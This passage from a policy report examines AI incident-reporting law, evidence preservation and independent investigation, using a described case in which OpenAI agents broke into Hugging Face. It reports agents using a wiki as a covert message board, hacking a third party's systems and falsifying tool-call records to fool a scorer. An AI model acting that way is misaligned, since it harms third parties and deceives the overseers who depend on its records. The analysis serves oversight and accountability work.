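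The provider must then investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Retraining the model, rewriting its standing instructions or rebuilding a server could all do that. The provider can still shut down a dangerous agent at once, and after informing the authorities it doesn't need their permission to alter the system. It would be wise to copy the model, instructions and logs before making any changes.

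The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, and older guides still give that date. According to the law firm Cooley, the EU published an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on July 24, and it took effect three days later. Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products. Article 73 is in a different part of the Act, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it seems to have no practical effect before those dates.

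Article 55 of the Act already places a separate duty on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. They must "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission (2025) confirms in its draft guidance on Article 73 that this duty is distinct. It doesn't require providers to log everything, so an incident that a provider fails to notice may go undocumented.

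The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, reports that it can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers also risk a fine if their answers are incomplete or misleading, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

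It is still unclear how serious an incident must be before a provider has to report it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) raises this problem over the RubyGems security incident, on which OpenAI had filed no formal report. OpenAI did file one about the German wiki that its agents used as a message board, but the Commission would not say when it did so, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

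The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a reporting deadline of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The wiki case does not clearly fit either category, because nobody has shown that it caused measurable harm.

### State laws and proposals in Congress

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

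- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes actual harm. SB 53 defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
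- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The report needs to contain only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. SB 53 does not require the developer to keep transcripts or logs. Its only retention rule requires developers that redact their published safety documents to keep the redacted information for five years. A developer could therefore comply with SB 53 and still delete every transcript of an incident, though other laws might forbid that.

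The public cannot obtain the incident reports through records requests. State officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. CalMatters (2025) notes that companies' trade secrets may be removed first. The list does not include the victim, who may need the information most. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it.

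New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The insurance publisher IRMI says a report under the act must contain the same four items as in California. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

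New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but it runs from when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A developer that takes a month to make that determination could still report on time.

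The main plans for frontier AI in Congress were still proposals in early December 2026. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. None creates a duty today, and none would override stronger state laws.

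### The rules applied to the Hugging Face break-in

These laws are hard to apply to the Hugging Face case because most of the attacking agents ran on OpenAI's unreleased prototype, not on GPT-5.6 Sol.

California's law covers internal models, including the unreleased prototype. The obstacle to mandatory reporting was the law's definition of an incident. Nobody died or was injured, so the case could qualify only as deception. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in July that the case arguably met some parts of that definition but might not meet them all. The hardest part to satisfy was a materially increased catastrophic risk. They also noted that public accounts did not yet establish whether the agents had tried to hide anything.

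Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold". METR published its finding of falsified tool-call records 16 days later. That finding strengthens the case for deception, but the agents were trying to fool a scorer, and a scorer may not count as the developer's "controls or monitoring". The finding also does not settle the question of catastrophic risk.

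The timing illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main objection, which is that a developer may need a full investigation to know whether it has to report, even though reports are meant to tell the government that there is something to investigate.

A duty to report would have added little in this case. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on July 20, so a report to California would have been due by August 4, two weeks after the company told the public. The report would not have had to include any transcripts.

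OpenAI has since asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It also asked for a lower threshold, which may be the more useful change. The law would then cover conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information, a description that fits the Hugging Face break-in well.

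In Europe, the prototype's status matters more, because the duties in Article 55 of the AI Act begin when a provider places a model on the market. The Act also excludes research and testing before that point, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. An accidental escape from a closed test is hard to classify as either excluded testing or testing in real-world conditions.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report this incident but that developers may not have to report future ones. The argument for a duty is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the prototype, because Sol was on the market and one of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face production machine. If the duty depended on Sol, OpenAI might not have had to report the same attack by the prototype alone.

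OpenAI informed the AI Office. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office found voluntary disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is now investigating both companies. Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these cases (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

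None of this amounts to a clear duty to keep the records METR needed.

| Evidence | What happened to it | Closest rule, and its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts with reasoning text | OpenAI kept them and shared about 1,300 | Articles 12 and 19: high-risk systems only, and not yet in effect |
| Exact times of actions | OpenAI supplied 20, and METR estimated the rest | Article 12: the same limits |
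| Message board | OpenAI copied it on July 20 | Article 55: applies to incidents a provider has noticed |
| The prototype itself | OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it | Article 73's rule on altering a system: high-risk systems only |
| What staff knew, and when | Outside METR's agreed scope | The AI Office's power to request information: disputed for unreleased models |

A test of hacking ability is not among the Act's high-risk uses, so the first two rows would be the same after December 2027. The investigation was possible because OpenAI had kept the transcripts for its own reasons and agreed to share them.

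### How courts treat electronic evidence

The US federal courts have more developed rules, which apply whether or not an AI law does. A party that wants to use a record must first authenticate it by producing enough evidence for a jury to find that the record is what the party says it is. For a log, a witness can describe the system that produced it and show that the system gives accurate results. Since 2017, a party has been able to submit a qualified person's written certification instead. A certification can also authenticate a copy of data if the qualified person has verified the copy, usually by comparing hashes.

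The standard for authenticating a record is fairly low, and meeting it does not establish that the record is true. OpenAI could authenticate a transcript that contained falsified tool calls, and the opposing party could then cite those entries to argue that the rest of the record deserves less weight.

The chain of custody is the account of who has held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did with it. A gap usually reduces the weight a court gives the evidence rather than excluding it. For an agent's log, the account should begin with the program that recorded it, because even a perfect account that starts when the police arrive doesn't cover the weeks before. METR's transcripts would be questioned on this point because OpenAI had stored and selected them and no outsider held an earlier hash of them.

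An AI model's analysis of a log raises another problem because the model cannot take an oath or be cross-examined. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published for comment a proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, which would require some machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony. The errors METR recorded in its analysis agents' work suggest that this standard could be hard to meet.

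Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure deals with lost electronic records. A court asks three questions before it can act under the rule:

1. Should the party have preserved the information because a lawsuit had begun or was reasonably foreseeable?
2. Did the party lose it by failing to take reasonable steps?
3. Is it impossible to restore the information or obtain it elsewhere?

If the answer to all three is yes and the loss has harmed the other side's case, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to repair that harm. The court may impose the most severe penalties only if it finds that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information. It may then presume that the lost records were unfavourable to that party, tell the jury to do so, dismiss the case or enter judgment against the party.

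Suppose a customer tells a company that its agent has destroyed the customer's files and threatens to sue. The company's logs are deleted automatically after 30 days, and nobody turns this off. If the company was only careless, the court might let the customer tell the jury about the missing logs. If a manager's email shows that the company let the logs expire to weaken the customer's case, the company could lose the whole lawsuit. If the model provider still has a full copy, the evidence does not count as lost and Rule 37(e) penalties are unavailable, so an independent record can protect an honest operator as well as its accuser.

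The rule depends on the party's intent, and an AI agent is not a party. If an agent deletes a log to fool a scorer, that does not obviously mean its operator intended to deprive anyone of evidence. But an operator that knows its agent can delete logs, and lets it keep that access after someone threatens to sue, would struggle to show that it took reasonable steps to preserve them.

Anyone who knowingly destroys or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation can face up to 20 years in prison.

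### Who sets the terms of an outside investigation

No law gave METR a right to OpenAI's records, so it had to negotiate access. The two agreed on July 29 that METR would answer seven questions. Six were about the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the test had contributed to the behaviour.

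The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. It also left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had compromised its systems, and how well the company had investigated and responded. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description.

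METR still called the exercise "an excellent precedent", with good reason. OpenAI let outsiders in during its own investigation, made nine researchers available for detailed conversations, and twice invited the team back when METR pointed out gaps in the data.

Critics objected mainly to the scope. Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had barely addressed OpenAI's organisational failures. OpenAI's own report covered the period before and after the attack, but Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that it left out the specific prompt the company had given the agents. Outsiders therefore can't compare the agents' conduct with their exact instructions.

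Others argued that an investigation is not independent if the company can edit the report and decide whom to invite next time. METR's own account partly supports this argument. METR acknowledges knowing that its work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders, and that this affected its judgement while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. It stands by its conclusions, and there is no particular reason to doubt them, but readers cannot know what METR would have added had it not needed to consider future invitations.

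Some critics asked for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States. The NTSB can investigate without an airline's invitation. After an accident, the operator must preserve the wreckage, flight recorders and other records until the NTSB takes custody of them or releases them. Manufacturers can contribute expertise, but the NTSB decides what caused the accident.

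Companies have a reasonable security argument against copying this model. A prototype that can break into other companies is dangerous to share, and each additional person with access makes theft more likely. OpenAI told METR that even its own researchers could no longer use the prototype. However, METR's staff already worked on OpenAI's premises and could have run supervised experiments there without taking the model away.

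Trade secrets are a better reason to limit publication than to limit investigators' access. OpenAI removed details of how it had trained and used the prototype, which competitors would want to know. NTSB investigators hear the cockpit recording, but the law forbids the board to release it and lets it publish only the relevant parts of the transcript. AI investigators could similarly read all the reasoning text and publish only what supports their findings. Neither security nor trade secrecy is an obvious reason to stop them from asking how managers responded to the June alert.

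The argument about incentives is strong while investigations are voluntary. Arnold and Llerena observe that companies that disclose incidents face more scrutiny than those that stay quiet. If METR had insisted on unlimited access, OpenAI might have refused, and the public would know much less about the falsified records. A legal duty would remove the option to refuse. Congress also made cooperating with the NTSB less risky by barring the agency's accident reports from lawsuits for damages, though parties can still obtain the underlying facts by other means.

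Companies could not investigate every incident this way. The Decoder reports that METR had documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, and that the group wants companies to record all such incidents but investigate only the most serious in depth. A full investigation could take weeks or months. It would include searching the training data for similar behaviour and, ideally, retraining models without parts of that data to see what changes. A narrower inquiry, like the one at OpenAI, could first establish the basic facts.

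A duty to investigate could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment with no minimum standard, a company has a reason to assess less carefully. A company would likewise have a reason not to keep transcripts, since it will find fewer incidents to investigate without them. Lawmakers who want investigations like the NTSB's would therefore also need to require companies to keep logs, just as aircraft are required to carry flight recorders.
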